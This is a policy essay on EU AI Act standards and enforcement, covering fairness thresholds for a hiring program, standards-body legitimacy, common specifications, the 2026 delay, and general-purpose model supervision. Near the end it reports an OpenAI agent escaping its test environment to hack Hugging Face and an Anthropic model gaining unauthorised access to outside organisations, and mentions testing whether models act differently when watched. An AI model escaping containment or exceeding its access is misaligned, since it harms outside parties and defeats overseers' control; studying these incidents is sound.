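Gornet and Maxwell argue that standards should define ways to measure fairness but should not choose which definition suits a particular use, set an acceptable level of unfairness, or decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness. They compare a threshold for unfairness to a threshold for how much discrimination the law will accept. They write that whether someone has violated a person's rights depends on the context and is for a judge to decide. A threshold could also let a company call its program "fair enough" and stop improving it.

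Gornet and Maxwell also question the standards bodies' right to decide. CEN and CENELEC are private associations, and industry has a large role in standardisation. Their members are experts in technology, not in fundamental rights. An earlier version of the Commission's request for AI standards told the two bodies to gather expertise on rights, but Gornet and Maxwell doubt that this would be enough to give them legitimacy. They report that ANEC, which represents European consumers in standardisation, has advised against using harmonised standards to define or apply fundamental rights or ethical principles.

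Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, made the complaint that led to the Ombudsman's inquiry. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards, and that the public should know which organisations the experts represent. The European Commission replied that it had a record only of which national standards body had appointed each expert, not of their other affiliations. It cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. ETUC reports that 146 of 195 eligible participants responded and warns that the responses may not be representative. The survey also gives little information about who has time to write drafts, which could matter more than the number of people in each group. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to be more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission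 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

There is some democratic control over the result. The Commission decides whether to cite a standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can then object formally. If one does, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Gornet and Maxwell note that neither Parliament nor the member states have a veto. If a standard permitted a 20 percent gap, a rejected applicant could not object formally, and would have to persuade a government or Parliament to do so.

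Gornet and Maxwell's argument about authority is stronger than their claim that numerical limits are "nearly impossible" for AI because its behaviour is probabilistic. HIV tests have numerical limits even though their results are probabilistic, and China has set numerical limits for chatbots. Setting a limit for the hiring program is difficult because people disagree about which gap matters and how large it may be, although the gaps can be measured.

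A standard that leaves out the limit can still contain value judgements. Gornet and Maxwell give the example of measures that compare error rates across groups in face recognition. A system with error rates of 1, 1, 1 and 9 percent for four groups has the same average as one with 3 percent for each, so a standard that used the average would hide the fourth group's high error rate. Comparing the best group with the worst would reveal it, but that measure is less stable, because a slight change in the settings can alter the result completely.

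Gornet and Maxwell propose that standards list all the fairness measures known in the literature, but they also expect companies to advertise whichever measure makes their product look fair. A better standard would require companies to report the same full set of results every time, including scores and invitation rates at several cut-offs. Gornet and Maxwell mention a similar proposal by Laux and colleagues, in which standards would ensure that users, regulators and judges routinely receive meaningful information about a system's ethical performance.

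For the hiring program, this would give a court good evidence but leave the decision to the judge. EU equality law already allows an employer to justify a practice that disadvantages one group if the practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The judge could examine the job, the cut-off and the alternatives. However, the case would start only after someone had lost a chance of a job, and it might last for years. Meanwhile, the provider would not know how large a gap was acceptable.

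### Limits for each sector

Bisconti and Galisai propose that general standards specify how to test, while separate standards for each sector set the performance thresholds. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) makes a similar proposal for robustness. It argues that robustness depends on which aspects of performance should stay stable, what disturbances the system must withstand, and where it operates. Robustness might mean that the X-ray program finds the same tumours with a different scanner, or that the hiring program gives a CV the same score when the applicant changes the layout.

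In its request for standards, the Commission already recognises that providers need a range of technical options to choose from, depending on a system's purpose. *Lost in Vagueness* finds that the planned standards do not yet offer this detail because they are still meant to cover every sector at once. The paper suggests several layers of standards, with the more specific ones adding what each context requires.

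This approach makes the most sense for products like the X-ray program. A committee for chest X-rays could specify the diseases, scanners and patients, and set a minimum sensitivity for each. Doctors can often establish the right diagnosis later, and medical regulators have experience weighing missed cases against false alarms.

Recruitment is less suitable. Employers rarely find out how well the people they rejected would have done, so a committee would have trouble establishing the right scores. It could still set different limits for different jobs. A program that ranks warehouse workers might have to meet a tighter limit than one that selects firefighters, where a strength requirement could explain part of a gap between men and women. But if the European AI committee lacks the authority to decide how much inequality is acceptable, a committee of recruiters and software companies would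 too. Including trade unions and equality bodies would add more to the committee's knowledge than to its authority.

Sector standards would also take time, especially if their authors wait for the general methods. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that setting a standard takes six years on average, which the Commission wants to cut to four. Four years is a long time for AI, so regulators would need to be able to update the numbers in a sector standard without rewriting the rest.

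### Limits written by the Commission

The Commission could set the limit itself in a common specification, as it did for HIV tests. Article 41 of the AI Act allows this under certain conditions, including that the Commission has first asked a European standards organisation to write a harmonised standard (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 41*). Gornet and Maxwell add that the Commission may act where standards do not exist, are insufficient, or do not deal adequately with fundamental rights.

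This would answer part of the objection about authority. The Commission is a public body, and representatives of the member states vote on such measures. A national court hearing a dispute could ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the specification was valid.

But the Commission is an executive body, not a legislature, and any limit it set would still have to suit very different employers. It would also need evidence that a 10 percent gap does less harm than a 20 percent one, and that the limit would not lead companies to adjust scores in ways that hurt other applicants. The Commission had long experience with HIV tests, but hiring programs have no comparable record.

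The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications for the AI Act "at this stage". It said it would reconsider if the finished standards did not meet the requirements, and that it might issue guidance to fill gaps caused by the delay. The Brussels Times reports that in October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the general rules on standardisation, which would clarify the use of common specifications as a backup when standards are not ready. If Parts 4 and 5 take several years, the Commission may have to choose between writing its own specification for accuracy and letting providers set the limits.

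### A limit that starts an investigation

The positions are easier to reconcile if exceeding the limit leads to an investigation instead of an automatic failure. American federal agencies took this approach to hiring tests in 1978. Their guidelines generally treated a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. An employer could respond by showing that the test was related to the job.

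This rule would flag the hiring program at cut-offs of 50 and 70, where the women's invitation rate is 72 and 35 percent of the men's, but not at 40, where it is 88 percent. Because the rule applies to outcomes for applicants, it catches employers who use the same program in a more harmful way. The provider alone could not guarantee compliance, but it could test the program at several cut-offs and warn employers which ones exceeded the limit.

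An EU version could define the measurements in a general standard and set the limit in a common specification. A provider that found a gap above the limit would have to report it, investigate the cause, and either reduce the gap or justify it to an authority. A gap below the limit would not count as proof of fairness, so an applicant could still challenge it. Companies would have less certainty than kettle makers get from the 0.75 milliampere limit on leakage current, but more than if they had to choose their own limit.

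Some companies would probably still treat the limit as a target and stop reducing the gap once the women's rate reached 81 percent of the men's. An authority with few staff might also ignore all programs within the limit. Both problems would be worse if the law presumed that these programs complied, so the specification would need to state that meeting the limit only avoids the automatic investigation.

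## How authorities check and enforce the requirements

A limit that triggers an investigation helps a rejected applicant only if an authority can investigate. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so nobody has enforced them. But the Act sets out the steps for enforcing them, and the hiring program shows at which steps an authority would have an easy case.

### Who assesses the program before sale

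The company that sells the hiring program may assess it alone. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking. Other products follow different routes, some of which the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed in July:

| Product | Who assesses it | When the AI duties start |
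|---|---|---|
| Hiring program | the provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Face recognition in public places | a notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied harmonised standards | 2 December 2027 |
| X-ray program | a notified body, under medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Warehouse robot | depends on machinery law, to which the Commission must add AI requirements | by 2 August 2028 |

Makers of some products, such as toys, can normally avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards. If the toy contains high-risk AI, the amended Act allows this only if the maker has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's product requirements for such systems. Those standards do not exist yet, so for now the maker would need an assessment by a notified body.

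### What an authority can examine

The company must have its technical documentation ready before it sells the program, and keep it for ten years. It includes the test reports, the metrics, the risk management records and a list of the standards the company followed. If the company followed no standards, it must describe how it met the requirement. Small and medium-sized companies, and now somewhat larger ones, may use a simplified form that notified bodies must accept.

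The company also registers the program in a public EU database. The entry includes the instructions for use, so a rejected applicant could look up the declared accuracy. But registration is not approval, and no official has to check the figure before the program goes on sale.

Once the AI program is on sale, the national market surveillance authority can demand its documentation and the data used to train and test it. The authority can ask for the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. If the authority finds that the program breaks the rules and puts people's rights at risk, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the program, normally within 15 working days. If the company does nothing, the authority can ban the program in its own country. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, and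 if none does, the ban counts as justified.

A different body would be in charge if the company had built the program on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that deals with AI, supervises most such systems. It can enter business premises, question staff and order a company to explain how its system works. For each day a company refuses, it can face a penalty of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover, or up to 50,000 euros for a company with a turnover of 365 million euros a year.

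### What an authority has to prove

The company has to demonstrate on request that its program complies, so the authority does not start with the whole burden of proof. But an order must state its exact grounds, and the company can challenge it in court. What the authority needs depends heavily on how the requirement is written. Suppose that in one case a common specification limits the gap between men's and women's average scores to 10 percent on a prescribed set of applications, and in the other the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy:

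| Step | With a 10 percent limit | With "appropriate" |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | the company skipped the prescribed test or failed it | the company's own criteria were unsuitable for hiring |
| Documentation | the result is missing or does not match the data | the reasons given do not support the chosen metric and limit |
| Registration | the entry is missing or gives a false result | the entry is missing, or the declared figure is false or misleading |
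| Market surveillance | a repeat of the test gives more than 10 percent | which metric matters, what level is adequate, and that the program falls short |
| Order | the gap must come down to 10 percent | how much improvement would be enough |
| Fine | the breach and its seriousness | also that the company could have known what the law required |

Even with a numerical limit, a company can still dispute some results. The test has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, so if the authority measures 11 percent, the company would point out that the true gap could be 9. The specification could avoid this dispute by making the measured value decisive, as appliance standards do, or by requiring a larger sample.

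Lawyers have methods for interpreting words like "appropriate". DG CNECT's report on the code of practice for general-purpose models interprets a similar phrase, "appropriate resources", by looking at the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding rules, their purpose, and practice in other safety-critical industries. These methods would probably be enough to find a company at fault for never comparing men's and women's scores, but they would help much less in choosing between limits of 10 and 15 percent.

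An authority with weak evidence that a program is inaccurate may have a stronger case based on the company's records. If the company planned to test 2,000 applications and tested only 300, or forgot to register the program, the breach is easy to prove. Authorities enforcing vague requirements may therefore concentrate on missing paperwork, but applicants can learn little from that about whether the program treats them fairly.

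The Act also lets an authority intervene against a program that meets all the requirements but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, so meeting a numerical limit does not fully protect a harmful product. But the authority has to prove the risk, which is about as hard as proving that a level of accuracy was inappropriate.

Most breaches of a provider's duties carry a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, and the 2026 regulation extends this rule to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees. For a company with 500 employees and a turnover of 100 million euros, the maximum fell from 15 million euros to 3 million.

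### What the citation of EN 18286 changes

Following a standard has special legal effect only once the European Commission cites it in the Official Journal. EN 18286, the quality management standard, has had that effect since 14 October 2026, through what Digital Policy Alert lists as Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission had earlier considered the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for the same role but rejected it because its concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's.

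A standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers. The European Commission's request for AI standards describes a presumption for Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for the product; quality management is in Article 17. The 2026 regulation refers to a presumption for both sets of requirements, which fits the decision to cite EN 18286, the quality management standard.

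For the hiring program, this means an authority should accept a company quality management system that follows EN 18286. The authority can still find that the program's accuracy is inadequate, and the company can't rebut that finding by showing that it followed the standard. The standard may also help the authority, since it specifies which test records the company should keep.

The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, would have a larger effect. Suppose the Commission cites it as it stands, and the company follows every step but allows a gap of 25 percent. An authority that considers this too lenient would first have to overcome the presumption that the company manages risk properly. It could argue that the company ignored the state of the art or that the standard has shortcomings. The standard would therefore help the company legally without giving the authority a number to enforce.

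### Harmonised standards in court

Private associations write harmonised standards, so for years it was unclear whether courts should treat the standards as law. The EU's Court of Justice answered that question in a 2016 case about crushed rock. James Elliott Construction had used the rock under the floors of a building in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite, which swelled and damaged the building, so the company sued the supplier, Irish Asphalt. Their contract required the rock to meet an Irish version of a harmonised standard.

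The Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law because the Commission requests it, supervises the work and gives it legal effect by citing it. Judges can therefore ask the Court of Justice what a standard means. But the Court held that the standard did not bind the Irish court in a private contract dispute, on either how to prove that the rock conformed or whether it was fit for sale. A judge in a dispute over a hiring program could likewise consider evidence beyond the test in a standard.

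The ruling also led the European Commission to introduce guidance for checking standards before citing them, and to cite them in the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation. The Commission says it wants to avoid legal challenges, which is a reason to check AI standards carefully and probably slows the process.

People should be able to read standards without paying if those standards are law. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards, three of them on toys. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosure. By the same reasoning, anyone should be able to obtain EN 18286 from the Commission.

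The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. It argues that a draft has no legal effect before citation, so the public has no comparable right to see drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. Under this reading, people can see the acceptance criteria in a finished standard but not the discussion that produced them. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and concluded that standards get a meaningful review before approval. This decision, dated 25 November, is the one behind the Ombudsman's call for more openness.

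### Missed deadlines and a faster procedure

In May 2023, the Commission asked for the AI standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

In October 2025 the two organisations adopted exceptional measures to finish by the last quarter of 2026. The measures let them publish a draft directly if it passes the vote at the public comment stage, according to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*. Normally the national members vote again on the revised text.

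Skipping the second vote saves months, and the Commission still reviews every standard before citing it. But members lose their chance to reject changes that the drafters made in response to comments. That favours experts who can attend every drafting meeting, and trade unions and consumer groups have few such experts. The shortcut also helps only when members approve the first version, and they voted down the first version of EN 18286.

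### What Regulation 2026/1744 postponed

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems such as the hiring program and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, dated 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, changed Article 113 of the AI Act to delay the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

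The delay can be longer in practice, because a system already on the market when the high-risk requirements begin to apply to it is exempt until somebody significantly changes its design. A company that releases a hiring program in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes could sell it for years without meeting them. If the system is meant for use by public authorities, however, its provider must comply by 2 August 2030.

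The European Union's explanation, in the regulation's second recital, is that late standards and late preparations by national governments had made compliance more burdensome than expected. This argument has some force because, under the original timetable, the hiring program's duties would have started ten weeks before the Commission cited the first standard. Each company would have had to work out what "appropriate" meant, which would have been hardest for small companies.

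The argument against the delay is that more time does not solve the underlying problem. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 9 and 15, on risk management and accuracy, and the drafts still let the provider set acceptance limits. Meanwhile, applicants go without the Act's protection for another 16 months, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

Both arguments seem right, but the first depends on the standards being ready in time. The new dates are fixed, even if the standards are late. EN 18286 took about a year from the start of public comment to citation. At that pace, a standard on accuracy would have to go out for comment in December 2026 to be ready for the hiring program, and CEN-CENELEC's project has no draft listed. The regulation also adds to the standards bodies' work, because the Commission must now request standards that help companies comply with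 the AI Act and other product laws together.

### The separate route for general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models do not go through a conformity assessment before release. All of them must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act identifies partly by training compute, must also evaluate them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm such as cyberattacks, loss of human control or help with biological weapons. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

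The Act requires evaluations to reflect the state of the art but sets no pass mark. The code of practice adds detail, but signatories describe in a safety framework how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. The provider therefore largely sets its own limit, as with the hiring program. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

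Signatories to the code have a recognised way to show compliance, but signing does not bring a presumption of conformity. According to the European Parliament's briefing, only harmonised standards can do that, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. The AI Office can therefore still decide that following the code was not enough.

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission can request information, access a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of global annual turnover. But the Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", discussions with providers that began before its enforcement powers took effect.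 WSGR Data Advisor (2026) notes that the EU's data protection board and its fundamental rights agency have called for strong enforcement.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) treated the matter as the first test of the rules.

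Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It also reports that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is probably that the Act generally excludes testing before a model goes on the market, and at least the OpenAI agent was being tested. If the exclusion applies, a dangerous escape from a laboratory could fall outside rules meant to prevent loss of control. On 4 December, Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) cited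 a Bloomberg report that Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to face EU investigations.

So far, the AI Office has mostly asked companies questions. That is a reasonable start when the requirements are vague, because the answers show what different companies consider adequate. It could later use the best answers as evidence of the state of the art when challenging the other companies.

### American state laws

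In the United States, federal guidance on testing is voluntary, so developers can legally ignore NIST's draft on benchmarks. Some states have passed binding laws for the largest developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires them to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, imposes similar duties but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

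These laws hold developers to the promises in their own frameworks. If a developer promises an outside test before each release and then skips one, California's attorney general can prove the breach by comparing two documents, without having to show what level of safety would have been appropriate. But a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less, or by promising only "appropriate testing", which is as vague as the wording of the EU's AI Act and no easier to enforce.

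California's law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's limit is 3 percent of revenue, which would be $300 million for a developer with revenue of $10 billion. Publishing the frameworks may still have some effect in California, because customers, investors and journalists can compare them and ask why one company promises less than another.

### Staff, access and testing capacity

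Even a clear requirement needs somebody to check it. About a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025. When the Commission replied to the Ombudsman, seven of its representatives were following the standards committee. Five of them came from the unit that also supervises the Act's implementation, so the same small group helps to shape the standards and prepares to enforce the law.

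A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and the authorities of 27 countries, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission warns that enforcement also depends on governments giving their national authorities adequate resources. The 2026 regulation also provides for "adequate resources" for the AI Office, subject to the normal budget process, and allows it to recover its enforcement costs from operators that break the rules.

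Notified bodies may be another bottleneck. Those that already assess medical devices and similar products have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act, only about six months before the duties for those products begin. An assessor experienced with X-ray machines may have few staff who can judge training data or repeat a test on a neural network.

The amount of work varies with the requirement. Repeating a prescribed test on the hiring program might take an afternoon, because a computer can score 2,000 applications quickly. To prove that a 20 percent gap is worse than the state of the art, the authority might also have to get access to ten competing programs and test them.

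Agents take much more time to check. Suppose the AI Office wants to measure whether a model behaves differently when told it is being tested, and runs 10,000 tasks with that information and 10,000 without it. If each run takes half an hour and the provider allows 100 at once, the runs take 100 hours. Reading 5 percent of the records, at 15 minutes each, would take another 250 hours of staff time. An office could do this for a few important models but not for every update.

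Access can be a problem for companies as well as authorities. A small company that turns someone else's chatbot into a hiring program becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The amended Act requires the chatbot's original provider to describe known limitations and give the company technical access for testing. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody should turn its chatbot into a high-risk system. The small company would then still be responsible for the hiring program, even though it could not test it properly.

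With so few staff, authorities will often depend on other people to find problems. The AI Office has opened separate channels for complaints about the systems it supervises, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on general-purpose models. An employee might report, for example, that a provider ran a test five times and submitted only the run that passed. An authority that saw only the submitted report would be unlikely to discover this.
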